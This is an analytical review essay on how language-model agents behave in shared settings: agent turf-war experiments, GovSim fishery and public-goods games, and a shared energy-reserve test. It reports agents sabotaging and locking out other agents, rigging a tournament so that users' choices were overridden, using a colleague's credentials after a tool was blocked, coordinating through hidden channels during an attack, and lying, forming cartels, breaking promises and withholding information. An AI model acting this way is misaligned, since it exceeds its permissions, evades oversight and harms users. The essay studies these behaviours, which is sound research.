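The truces varied in quality. In many, the agents apologised, cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which is about the best outcome one could hope for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers handed over the codebase and gave up on what their users had asked for, although that decision belonged to the users.

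The experiment does not show what agents do when a resource is scarce. The server may have had plenty of processor time, memory and disk space for all three versions, and doubling those resources would not have helped, because only one version could replace the original. The agents had instructions that they could not all carry out. In the mathematics incident, by contrast, separate directories and a larger quota would presumably have let every agent finish.

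The agents also had very broad privileges. A Mythos Preview agent noted that it had full administrative control and could revoke the others' access, but called doing so "potentially harmful to real colleagues". Normally the operator of a shared machine can shut an agent out, but here any agent could shut out any other. If each agent had been able to change only its own files and processes, many of the episodes that ended by force would have had to end differently, though perhaps not in a truce. The shares in the table therefore depend on the permissions as well as the models.

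These results don't show how common turf wars are. Anthropic built the conflict into every episode, and most agents at work today presumably don't get instructions that contradict another agent's. The 98% is an estimate of what happens once three copies of Mythos 5 are in this situation. Estimating a real-world rate would also require knowing how often agents end up in it, and with what privileges.

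### When agents share without fighting

Agents that share something don't always fight. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, each with its own virtual machine and all sharing a forum. With Mythos Preview, the group built tools, specialised and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents that could not coordinate found 21 using 6.5 million. The group was not clearly more efficient, because about half of the flaws it found were outside the code that the separate agents had to search, and on the same code both methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. Anthropic reports no sabotage in the group. One agent's discovery did not undo another's work, and no agent could take over another's machine.

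A shared codebase is harder, because agents can break what others have written. In the game-building experiment, groups of up to 80 agents submitted changes to one project for 12 hours. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) and Opus 4.6 opened 980. The agents completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs accepted, mainly because each agent avoided the other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of work on shared files.

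This contention involved no hostility, and keeping to one's own files was a sensible response. That approach would not have helped the three migration agents, because they all needed to replace the same backend.

Agents have also cooperated when nobody wanted them to. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that left each other messages through an unintended channel while attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They shared attack methods, and some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that Mythos 5 agents in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories.

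Mythos 5 has both fought its copies and worked with them, so a fixed disposition towards rivals is unlikely to explain its behaviour. The stakes differed between these cases. An agent that shares an attack method can still use it and may get a useful one in return, whereas one that shares its quota has less left for itself. Too few cases are known to treat this as a reliable rule.

### Why did they fight?

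These conflicts were between copies of a single model. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, worry that well-behaved agents will lose out to worse-behaved ones, much as fishing boats that obey a warning lose the day's catch to boats that ignore it. That worry is reasonable for a mixed population of agents, but it does not explain these conflicts.

Focus on the task explains much of this behaviour. The migration agents attacked whoever undid their work, and nearly everything they did served the instruction they had received. For Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from training and found no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising behaviour that wasn't at least roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. In a simulated audit, a Mythos 5 agent had to submit a code change and found the usual tool blocked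 for security reasons. It used a colleague's credentials to finish the task, after noting in its reasoning that this was "ethically questionable". The agent had no rival and faced no threat. Anderson reads the migration test in a similar way, and expects overeager agents to cause surprising conflicts over increasingly subtle mistakes, even where they are supposed to cooperate.

An agent that sabotages others for the sake of its task can do as much damage as one that does so for its own sake. Task focus also doesn't explain everything the agents did. A Mythos 5 agent that cared only about its instruction would have kept its rivals locked out and finished the job. Those that reversed a lockout must have given weight to something else, such as the harm to the others or what a human would want. Some may have suspected a test, since Anthropic finds that Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many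 recent Claude models to consider that possibility. But when researchers suppressed this awareness in other tests, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically.

Agents also fought because they mistook each other's motives. Those that reached a truce often did so after they recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not being hostile. The word "paranoid" in the headline of TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026) fits the start of an episode, when an agent treats what may be another's ordinary work as an attack. It fits less well once two agents have begun to sabotage each other, because each is then right to think that the other is trying to stop it.

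That makes the ability to guess what others know and want especially valuable in the first few minutes. Anthropic blames the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on a recurring failure to consider the goals of others. Another of its tests supports this explanation, though it involved no conflict. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and could find the better one only if members shared facts that they alone knew and the others took them seriously. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. The migration agents needed a similar ability, because each was the only one who knew its own instructions. But Mythos 5 is also more capable than most of these models in other ways, so the two results don't prove that this ability produced the truces.

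Training can also make agents quicker to treat others as enemies. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic trained Claude to do business tasks and resist adversarial agents, the model began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. An agent that has learned to expect exploitation may also expect it on a shared server, where a colleague's work can look much like an attack.

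The evidence for self-preservation is weaker, even though agents seem to show it when they try not to be killed. In the migration test, each agent ran on its own virtual machine, and the agents fought over a different one. An agent that lost could no longer deploy its program, but it kept running. It was defending its work, so the test provides little evidence about whether it cared about its own survival.

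In the mathematics incident, the agents' own processes were at risk, but they had an instrumental reason to keep running, since a killed agent cannot solve its problem. Anthropic's other tests found little sign of a separate wish to exist. It tested Mythos 5 in about 2,900 simulated sessions, and another model scored the transcripts for unprompted self-preservation. Scores for this group of behaviours were very low and similar to those of earlier models. Users also complained that Mythos 5 sometimes gave up on complex tasks too soon. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found cases in which it stopped because of what looked like fatigue or worry about its token budget, without mentioning either. This would be odd if the model wanted above all to keep running, but a model that stops tasks early might still resist being killed by another agent.

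These tests mostly involve one model at a time, and, as Anderson points out, developers' system cards include only a few multi-agent tests. Repeating the mathematics incident with one change could help show whether agents defend themselves to finish the task or to preserve themselves. The experimenters would truthfully tell each agent that another copy was working on the same problem and would hand in the answer whatever happened. An agent that defended itself only to finish the task would then have little reason to resist. If agents evidently understood this but still hid and killed at the same rate, self-preservation would be a much better explanation than it is now.

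## Do language-model agents exhaust a shared stock, and do stronger models do better?

The three agents rewriting one backend could not all succeed, whatever they did. By contrast, agents in the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim) draw on a shared stock, and all of them do well as long as the group limits how much it takes. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simulation.

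### How GovSim works

Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent decides privately how much to catch. The simulation carries out all the catches at once and publishes them, and the agents then discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, as in the fishery that Rehm simulated. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock drops below 5 tons, after which nobody can catch anything. *Kant-Q* (2026), which reimplements the fishery, reports that if the agents ask for more fish than there are, the simulation allocates them one ton at a time to randomly chosen agents until the lake is empty.

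GovSim has two other scenarios with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats a hectare a month. In the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a river. The remaining grass or clean water doubles at the end of each month.

The maximum sustainable yield is the most a group can take each round without shrinking the stock. For a full lake, it is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. The table shows the tons of fish in the lake at the start of each month for three patterns of fishing.

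| Catch | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons each | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 tons each | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent takes 20 in month 1; otherwise 10 each | 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

If each agent tries to catch 12 tons a month, the group's monthly target is 60 tons, but by the third month only 40 are left and the agents empty the lake. Each agent ends up with 32 tons on average, compared with 120 if each had caught 10 tons a month for a full year.

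The safe catch also changes with the stock. If a single greedy catch brings the lake down to 80 tons, the group can safely take only 40 tons, or 8 per agent. If the agents go back to taking 10 tons each, they empty the lake in the fourth month.

An agent can still gain from being greedy if the others help repair the damage. After that greedy catch, the group can refill the lake by taking only 6 tons each for a month. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tons and each of the others gets 16, whereas everyone would have had 20 if nobody had been greedy. But if all five instead take 8 tons a month from then on, the lake doesn't recover, and the greedy agent has lost its extra 10 tons after five months. GovSim is therefore a fairly mild social dilemma, because a patient agent has good reason to hold back unless it expects the others to help refill the lake.

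### What the first tests found

Of the 13 models in the main results, eight never lasted the full 12 months, and they usually emptied the resource in the first month or two. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three scenarios, so these rates represent 8, 7 and 6 runs out of 15. That is too few runs to rank the three against each other, but the gap between them and the eight models that never survived is harder to attribute to chance.

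The models did better in the fishing scenario than in the ones with sheep or widgets. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because it involves only one quantity, while the shepherds have to think about both sheep and grass. If that is right, some of the failures had little to do with greed, since the incentive to overuse the resource was the same in all three scenarios.

Communication reduced overuse by 21% (22% in another passage of the paper), according to a test that removed discussions for the four models with survival rates above 10%. About 54% of what the agents said was negotiation, 45% was information, and 1% was excuses and punishment combined. The agents mostly used the discussions to agree on a limit, though GovSim in this form has no laws or fines to enforce it. Discussion cannot help a group that empties the lake in the first month, because the agents make their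 first catch before they first talk.

In another test, Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a sustainable pattern, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three runs. Equality fell more clearly, from 94 to 72 on a scale where 100 means that all agents catch the same amount. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. Because the newcomer was told to be greedy, the test measures how well a group copes with greed, not how often greed arises.

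To find out which skills helped models survive, Piatti and colleagues gave every model separate tests of 150 problems each. In one test, the model was asked for the sustainable limit but not told what the other agents would do, so it had to form its own belief about them. They report a correlation of 0.83 between this ability and survival time, although their regression's R² of 0.82 would imply a correlation of about 0.91. Choosing a sustainable catch when alone predicted survival even better, with an R² of 0.92, yet no model made that choice more than 30% of the time. Stronger models tend to do better on all such tests, so the correlations cannot show which skill made the difference.

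### A moral principle or a number?

Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents could not foresee the combined effect of their catches. They tried a prompt based on universalisation, a way of judging an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. The prompt added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount and giving the correct figure. On average, groups given this prompt survived four months longer, and each agent gained 29 more units.

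That sentence contains both a moral idea and a number, which is the answer to the arithmetic. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, compared several kinds of prompt and concluded that most of the improvement came from the number. Prompts with explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, mostly with three runs per set-up. The models from the original study succeeded or failed as they had before. The table gives the average number of months that groups survived.

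| Model | Without the added sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

The sentence stating the safe limit had its most striking effect on GPT-4o-mini. Without it, every agent took 20 tons and the lake was empty after one month. With it, the group fished perfectly for a year. If the model had simply been taking as much as it could, learning the limit would hardly have changed its behavior so completely. GPT-4o, by contrast, fished too little. Its groups survived without the sentence, but each agent caught only 71 tons in the year, compared with 116 when the sentence was included. These results are what one would expect if uncertainty about the safe limit had caused both the overfishing and the underfishing.

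Another experiment by Curvo and colleagues complicates this explanation. They replaced the fish with trash that piles up in a shared house, and the agents had to spend effort removing it. The researchers describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent, yet most models that failed with fish succeeded with trash, including GPT-4o-mini without any hint. The agents sometimes discussed a rota, which they never did in the fishery. They may have learned from human writing that housemates take turns with chores, in which case they could follow that custom instead of calculating.

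Later work weakened the original claim that only the largest models can sustain the stock. Silverio and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to reason, could also sustain it. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (2025), van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues found that models with reasoning-oriented training beat general models of similar size but used more compute. They also found that explicit limits helped older models greatly, while newer models handled implied limits better.

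Prompting can also replace some of the discussion. *Theory of Scene* (2026) has agents first work out whether their roles overlap and whether they are competing for the same thing. In its fishery example, all five agents choose 10 tons in the first month without any of them proposing it.

### One careless member

Curvo and colleagues found that groups of five agents fishing a shared lake did worse as GPT-4o-mini agents replaced more of the DeepSeek-V3 agents. With one GPT-4o-mini agent, every run lasted the full year. That agent overfished at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. With two, only one run in three lasted that long, and with three, the fish stock collapsed in the first month.

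GPT-4-turbo fished perfectly among its own copies, but groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini lasted only 3.7 months on average. Curvo and colleagues don't explain why these groups failed when those with DeepSeek-V3 survived. They lasted about as long as the group in the last row of the earlier table, where one agent takes 20 tons and the group then returns to 10 each. In a mixed group whose conversation the researchers quote, a DeepSeek-V3 agent suggested returning to 10 tons each after GPT-4o-mini had caught 20. That catch is right for a full lake, but too much for one that has just been overfished. The DeepSeek-V3 agents in the surviving groups fished below the usual limit when they needed to, which let the stock recover.

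Agreeing on a limit would therefore not be enough to protect a stock. The agents also have to notice when the limit is out of date, and those that did no harm have to accept a smaller catch for a while.

### When better reasoning leads to less cooperation

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models did worse in a public-goods game, where agents contribute to a shared pot instead of taking from one. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven agents are in one group, each token contributed returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. An agent therefore maximizes its own payoff for the round by contributing nothing, although every agent earns more if they all contribute.

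The agents could not talk, but they could choose between two groups each round. In one, members could pay to reward or punish each other, while the other had no sanctions. The prompts contained the rules and the history but no suggested goal.

The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. Conventional models never free-rode and contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models all averaged less, from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. o1-mini free-rode in 69% of its choices. Its stated reason for one of them was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". That calculation is correct, so a lack of ability cannot explain the choice.

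Free-riding was less consistent than the title implies. o3-mini never free-rode at its medium setting and did so only 7% of the time at its low setting. The rates for o1-preview (51%) and o3-mini at its high setting (30%) come from one run each. The evidence that reasoning models give less is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally free-ride.

This is consistent with the reasoning models' success in GovSim. An agent that calculates its own interest well should often hold back in the fishery, but give nothing in the public-goods game unless it expects the others to respond. Better reasoning can therefore lead to both restraint and free-riding without any change in the agent's goals. Communication may also explain part of the difference, since only the GovSim agents could talk to each other.

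The public-goods game is arguably the better guide for agents that share a rate limit, because an agent gets little back from the calls it leaves for others, just as a player gets little back from the tokens it contributes in the game.

### Hundreds of agents at once

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. Asking a model for every decision would have taken a huge number of calls, so each model described strategies in advance and turned them into short programs, which played 20 rounds against each other. The researchers asked for both collective and exploitative strategies and left the model to interpret those words. They collected 512 strategies of each kind from most of the six models. The programs could not communicate.

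One of the three games involves a shared stock. With n agents and a stock of S, a restrained agent takes S/2n and a greedy one takes S/n. If all are restrained, half of the stock remains and grows back completely, and each agent earns 2 per round, or 40 over the game. If all are greedy, each earns 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Mixed groups can deplete the stock more slowly. The remaining stock can at most triple between rounds, so a group with a fixed mix of agents can sustain it in the long run only if more than two-thirds are restrained.

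Only Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved the best possible result at every group size, and only when all of its strategies were collective. All the models did worse as the groups grew, since each agent then had less influence on the outcome.

According to the abstract of the February 2026 version, newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put their own gain first. In the resource game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini did almost as badly as possible unless most strategies were collective. Two older models without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, did better when most strategies were not collective.

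But the older models may look better because they followed the instruction less. Mistral's collective and exploitative strategies in this game differed by only 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for Claude. A model that barely responds to requests for either exploitation or cooperation will seem cooperative in an exploitative group. Llama and Mistral also failed to turn some of their ideas into working programs, and the researchers kept only the programs that worked, which probably favoured simple strategies. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best in the public-goods game when every strategy was exploitative. These findings make age a doubtful explanation. A revised version of the study tests only Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, so it does not repeat the comparison with older models.

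The effect of group size seems better supported. Willis and colleagues simulated a population of 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned most. In groups of four, a collective attitude prevailed in the resource game in all 100 simulations, and the population achieved 73% of the possible improvement over the worst outcome. In groups of 64, an exploitative attitude prevailed in every simulation, and the population achieved 5% of the possible improvement.

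Chance helps explain this. If half of the users are collective, a random group of four is entirely collective one time in 16, and such a group earns far more than the rest, so others copy it. A group of 64 is almost never entirely collective, and exploitative agents can benefit from the cooperative ones in nearly every group. The revised version found a similar gap with newer models. When each agent played 16 games per generation, groups of four achieved 90% of the possible improvement and groups of 64 achieved 14%.

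The agents in these populations could not make agreements or exclude anyone. Willis and colleagues give a shared, rate-limited API as an example of such a dilemma, but an operator of that API could cap each agent's use.

### Unable or unwilling?

The failures of the 2024 models look mostly like inability, since many of those models fished sustainably once they had the right number. Later models' failures are harder to explain this way. In a fishing game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent announced that it would catch nothing and then took five fish. It correctly reasoned that this kept the total below the safe limit of nine, so the lake was unharmed, but it broke its promise in order to get more fish.

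*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt that calculation is enough. Four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to its original size. When GPT-5 agents had equal power, all five runs lasted 12 rounds and the agents took the full sustainable amount. Borah then made one agent a king, which chose last and could take everything that remained. No GPT-5 run survived, and the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average.

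The king could see exactly how much remained, so its calculation was easier than the equal agents'. The others may also have taken more because they expected the king to take the rest, so the king may not be solely to blame. With GPT-4o, every run survived even with a king, so a model stronger in most other ways did worse here. The game is also more forgiving than GovSim in one respect, because all agents receive an equal share of the value left in the pool each round. Taking another $3 gains an agent 1 point and loses it 0.75. That may be why groups of equal GPT-4o-mini agents always survived in Borah's game but failed at once in the fishery.

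*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the two explanations. Ten agents had to complete tasks using pieces of information that other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. Unlike the players in the public-goods game, these agents had the explicit goal of maximising the group's revenue. The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. If software makes all the requests, any remaining shortfall should come from agents that don't share. If software answers all the requests, it should come from agents that ask badly or don't hand in finished work. The table gives output as a percentage of what perfect play achieved.

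| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

o3 could do the work almost perfectly when it did not depend on other o3 agents to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking. Across the eight models in the study, general capability had almost no relation to performance, though eight models are too few to rule one out.

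o3-mini's figures are odd. When nothing was automated, it answered about 95% of requests and reached half of the possible output. Automating the requests should have made its work easier, but its output fell by two-thirds. The number of automatic requests may have changed how it responded, so not all of that shortfall can safely count as unwillingness.

Withholding information also differs from taking too much of a scarce resource because the agent gains nothing by it, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff would have been indifferent to sharing. Yadav and colleagues examined the agents' private reasoning and concluded that weak performers often withheld information as a deliberate strategy. Some agents may have treated the task as a contest, since some models behaved less competitively when they could not see how many tasks the others had completed.

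Different remedies helped with the two kinds of failure. Telling models the best procedure (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, hand in work at once) roughly doubled the output of those that were bad at the task. For models that withheld information, a small bonus for each truthful reply worked better.

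## Does an instruction to keep running make agents overdraw a shared reserve?

*Draining the Energy Commons* is the most direct test of a self-maintenance objective on a shared reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each of four agents to "maintain your own operational continuity for as long as the run lasts". The agents, all copies of one model, play households that produce and use electricity and share an energy reserve. Their instructions do not ask them to cooperate, protect the reserve or consider the group.

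### One day and one night

Each round has a day and a night. During the day, an agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which it can store in its own battery or contribute to the reserve. The reserve also refills by itself. At night the agent needs 10 kWh, and it can switch off up to 3 kWh of that (curtailment). Its battery covers as much of the remaining need as possible, and the agent can then request energy from the reserve. If the requests add up to more than the reserve holds, each agent gets the same fraction of its request. Expensive grid power covers any remaining need.

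An agent that stores all its surplus and switches nothing off is 2.75 kWh short each night, so four such agents together need 11 kWh a night. The reserve starts with 30 kWh and can hold 60. Heavy use slowly reduces that capacity, and letting the reserve fall below 30% of its capacity reduces it further. Some of the lost capacity returns with light use.

The agents cannot talk, trade or see what the others have taken. Each agent sees its own battery, the reserve's current level and capacity, and the refill expected that day. No agent has a record of earlier rounds or knows that the run will last 24 rounds.

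An agent also cannot request more energy than it needs to cover that night's shortfall, so it cannot store reserve energy in its own battery. The experiment can therefore show agents using more energy than the reserve can replace, but not hoarding it.

### The reserve refills fastest when half full

The reserve follows the logistic growth rule, which *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes as the workhorse of fisheries economics. If the reserve holds S and its capacity is K, it gains this much in a round:

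growth = rS(1 − S/K)

Here r is the growth rate. Growth is slow when the reserve is nearly empty, because there is little to grow from, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room left. The slope of this formula, r − 2rS/K, is zero when S = K/2, so growth peaks when the reserve is half full. The peak is rK/4, which is the maximum sustainable yield.

With a capacity of 100 and a growth rate of 0.4, the reserve gains 10 units a round when it holds 50, but only 7.5 when it holds 25 or 75. If its users need 12 units a round, the demand-to-yield ratio is 12/10, or 1.2. Starting from 50, the reserve loses 2 units in the first round. Each loss lowers the next refill, so the losses grow. The reserve holds 28 units after nine rounds and runs out in the fourteenth.

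At a ratio of exactly 1, users can take 10 units a round from a half-full reserve forever, but if the reserve ever drops below half, the same use will slowly drain it. A ratio below 1 leaves some room for error.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the agents' total need at 11 kWh and lowered the reserve's growth rate from 0.917 to 0.611. The peak yield fell from 13.75 kWh to 9.17 kWh, which raised the ratio of need to peak yield from 0.8 to 1.2. The agents' needs, batteries and instructions stayed the same, so any difference between these conditions comes from how fast the reserve refills.

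### What the agents did

The researchers ran each of three models ten times in each of six conditions, for 180 runs in all. For each run, they calculated the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was below half of its current capacity at the end of each night, as a proportion of that half, averaged over the run. The gap is 0 if the reserve is at least half full at the end of every night and 1 if it is always empty then.

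| Condition | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 0.8 (abundance) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.0 (equality) | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| Ratio 1.2, faster refill and higher need | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 |
| Ratio 1.2, more reasoning | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 |

For each model, all ten runs at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than any of the ten at equality. If the ratio made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 184,756, because there are that many ways to divide 20 runs into two groups of ten. The same was true at 1.2 and with faster refill. The largest p-value was about 0.00005 after correction for the nine comparisons. The effect of scarcity is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but these tests don't identify its cause.

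The condition with faster refill tested whether the gaps arose because the reserve recovered too slowly in the scarce conditions. The researchers restored the growth rate to 0.90 and raised the agents' total need to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. The gaps widened, so slow recovery cannot be the whole explanation.

At a ratio of 1.2 in the main test, 29 of the 30 runs left the reserve practically empty. On average, this happened in round 14 for Grok, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT. During the first 12 rounds, the agents' requests averaged 1.21 times the peak yield. Gemini's requests were the highest, at 1.48 times, but that figure probably overstates its net use. Its agents could request only what their batteries did not cover, so they must have stored less of their surplus, presumably because they gave some of it to the reserve and later drew it back.

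The agents could have kept the reserve going if each had switched off about 0.46 of its 3 flexible kWh, because their total need exceeded the peak yield by only 1.83 kWh. Once the reserve was empty, each was 2.75 kWh short every night, six times the cut that would have preserved it. At least 93% of the grid power that the agents had to buy was bought in the second half of the run.

The Grok agents cut their use only after the shortage began. With the reserve empty, the four agents were short about 110 kWh in total over the last ten rounds. They bought only 28 kWh from the grid in the whole run, so they must have covered most of the shortfall by switching things off.

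### When wanting to continue favours restraint

According to the instrumental argument, almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and keep running. But when the reserve is shared, as in Rehm's fishery, an agent that aims to keep running has a reason to leave some of the stock. Whether this reason is strong enough to prevent overdrawing depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rounds.

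Economists express this with a discount factor, the weight given to each round relative to the one before. A loss 14 rounds away counts 49% as much as the same loss now if the discount factor is 0.95, and 23% as much if it is 0.90.

If the four agents at a ratio of 1.2 always request everything they need, the reserve lasts about 14 rounds, and from then on each agent is 2.75 kWh short every night. If each instead switches off 0.46 kWh a night from the start, its nightly loss is a sixth as large but begins immediately. Restraint is better for the group if a loss 14 rounds away counts for more than a sixth of the same loss now, which is true for any discount factor above about 0.88.

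A self-interested agent needs more patience than that, because it bears all the loss from its restraint but shares the benefit with three others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used two benchmarks to calculate how much more. In the social planner benchmark, one policy for all four agents maximises the group's total. In the open-access benchmark, each agent maximises its own total, given what the others do. In both, a kWh of grid power counts as twice as bad as a kWh switched off.

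The planner kept the reserve gap at zero in all four main conditions, so the agents could have avoided draining the reserve. Self-interest alone does not drain it either, because open access also kept the gap at zero when the discount factor was 0.95. At a ratio of 1.2, the open-access gap was 0.582 with a discount factor of 0.90, 0.326 with 0.92 and zero from 0.94 upwards. The models' results fell between the open-access results for factors of about 0.90 and 0.92, which is why the researchers compare the agents to impatient optimisers. They add that the comparison does not measure a discount factor inside the models.

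An agent can also have a good reason to act impatiently. If it cares equally about every round but thinks each has a 10% chance of being the last, it should plan as though its discount factor were 0.90. The agents knew only that they should continue "for as long as the run lasts", and could reasonably have expected a short run. A wish to keep running therefore favours restraint only if the agent expects the run to last for some time.

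It also matters that these agents could not hoard energy. If they could move it from the reserve into private batteries, a patient agent that distrusted the others would have a reason to take as much as possible before the others did, so the same goal of continuing to run would help drain the reserve.

These results raise a problem for one proposed safeguard, which is to train agents to consider only the near future so that they cannot pursue harmful long-term plans. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that a group of such agents could still cause long-term harm by depleting a shared resource. An operator who wants short-sighted agents would then have to protect the resource another way, such as by capping withdrawals.

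### Were the agents really impatient?

Grok's results almost exactly match a simple rule in which each agent always stores its whole surplus, contributes nothing, switches nothing off while the reserve lasts and requests whatever it still lacks. In the study's equations, this rule gives a reserve gap of 0.355 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.58 at 1.2, and the reserve runs out in round 14. With faster refill and higher need, the gap is 0.72. Grok's gaps in these conditions were 0.355, 0.576 and 0.717.

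An agent can follow this rule without considering the future, so Grok may not have been weighing later rounds against the present one. The rule also gives a gap of zero at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, because the reserve can supply what the agents need. A healthy reserve at those ratios is therefore not evidence that the agents were looking after it.

The close match between Grok and the open-access benchmark at 0.90 is also less informative than it seems. The benchmark's gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 are almost the same as those from the simple rule, so its agents were probably requesting everything they needed too. Since no agent can request more than that, an even more impatient benchmark would presumably have the same gaps. With faster refill, the benchmark at 0.90 has a gap of only 0.193, far below Grok's 0.717. A discount factor of 0.90 therefore fits Grok in only two of the three scarce conditions,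 whereas the simple rule fits all three. GPT and Gemini drained the reserve more slowly than the rule would, so they must have shown some restraint.

The agents may also have misunderstood how the reserve refills. Their instructions describe "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", which is true only while the reserve is more than half full. The reserve starts exactly half full, and as it empties below that level, the refill shrinks.

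An agent that took the description literally could have concluded that taking 11 kWh a night was safe. If the refill were proportional to the free space and started at 9.17 kWh, it would reach 11 kWh when the reserve dropped to 24, and the reserve would then stay there. The figures the agent saw in the first round fit both this mistaken rule and the real one. The agent had no record of earlier rounds, so it could not notice later that the refill was shrinking.

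But the agents could be careful without knowing the growth rule. Each knew that four agents with the same role shared the reserve and that 9.17 kWh was due to flow in that day. If each took no more than a quarter of each day's inflow, the reserve could not shrink. In the first round, a quarter was about 2.29 kWh, slightly less than the 2.75 kWh each agent would normally need.

With more reasoning, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102 under the same instruction and incentives, which suggests that too little reasoning contributed to its overuse. If the agents had simply given little weight to later rounds, more reasoning would probably not have helped so much. But GPT and Grok did not improve, so too little reasoning does not explain all of the overuse.

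People make similar mistakes even when they have no rivals. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, mostly from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock alone. On average, they built up 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. The study attributes this to people misjudging how such systems respond to their actions. *Social Dilemmas are Only Part of the Story to Explain Overharvesting* found that most people who had a resource to themselves harvested it far from optimally, and linked this partly to how well they understood the instructions.

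The energy experiment has no single-agent condition, though it would be easy to add. One agent could manage a reserve a quarter of the size, with everything else scaled to match. If the agent still ran the reserve down, the cause could not be competition with other agents. If it conserved the reserve alone but not in a group, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills would be a much less likely explanation for the group's overdrawing.

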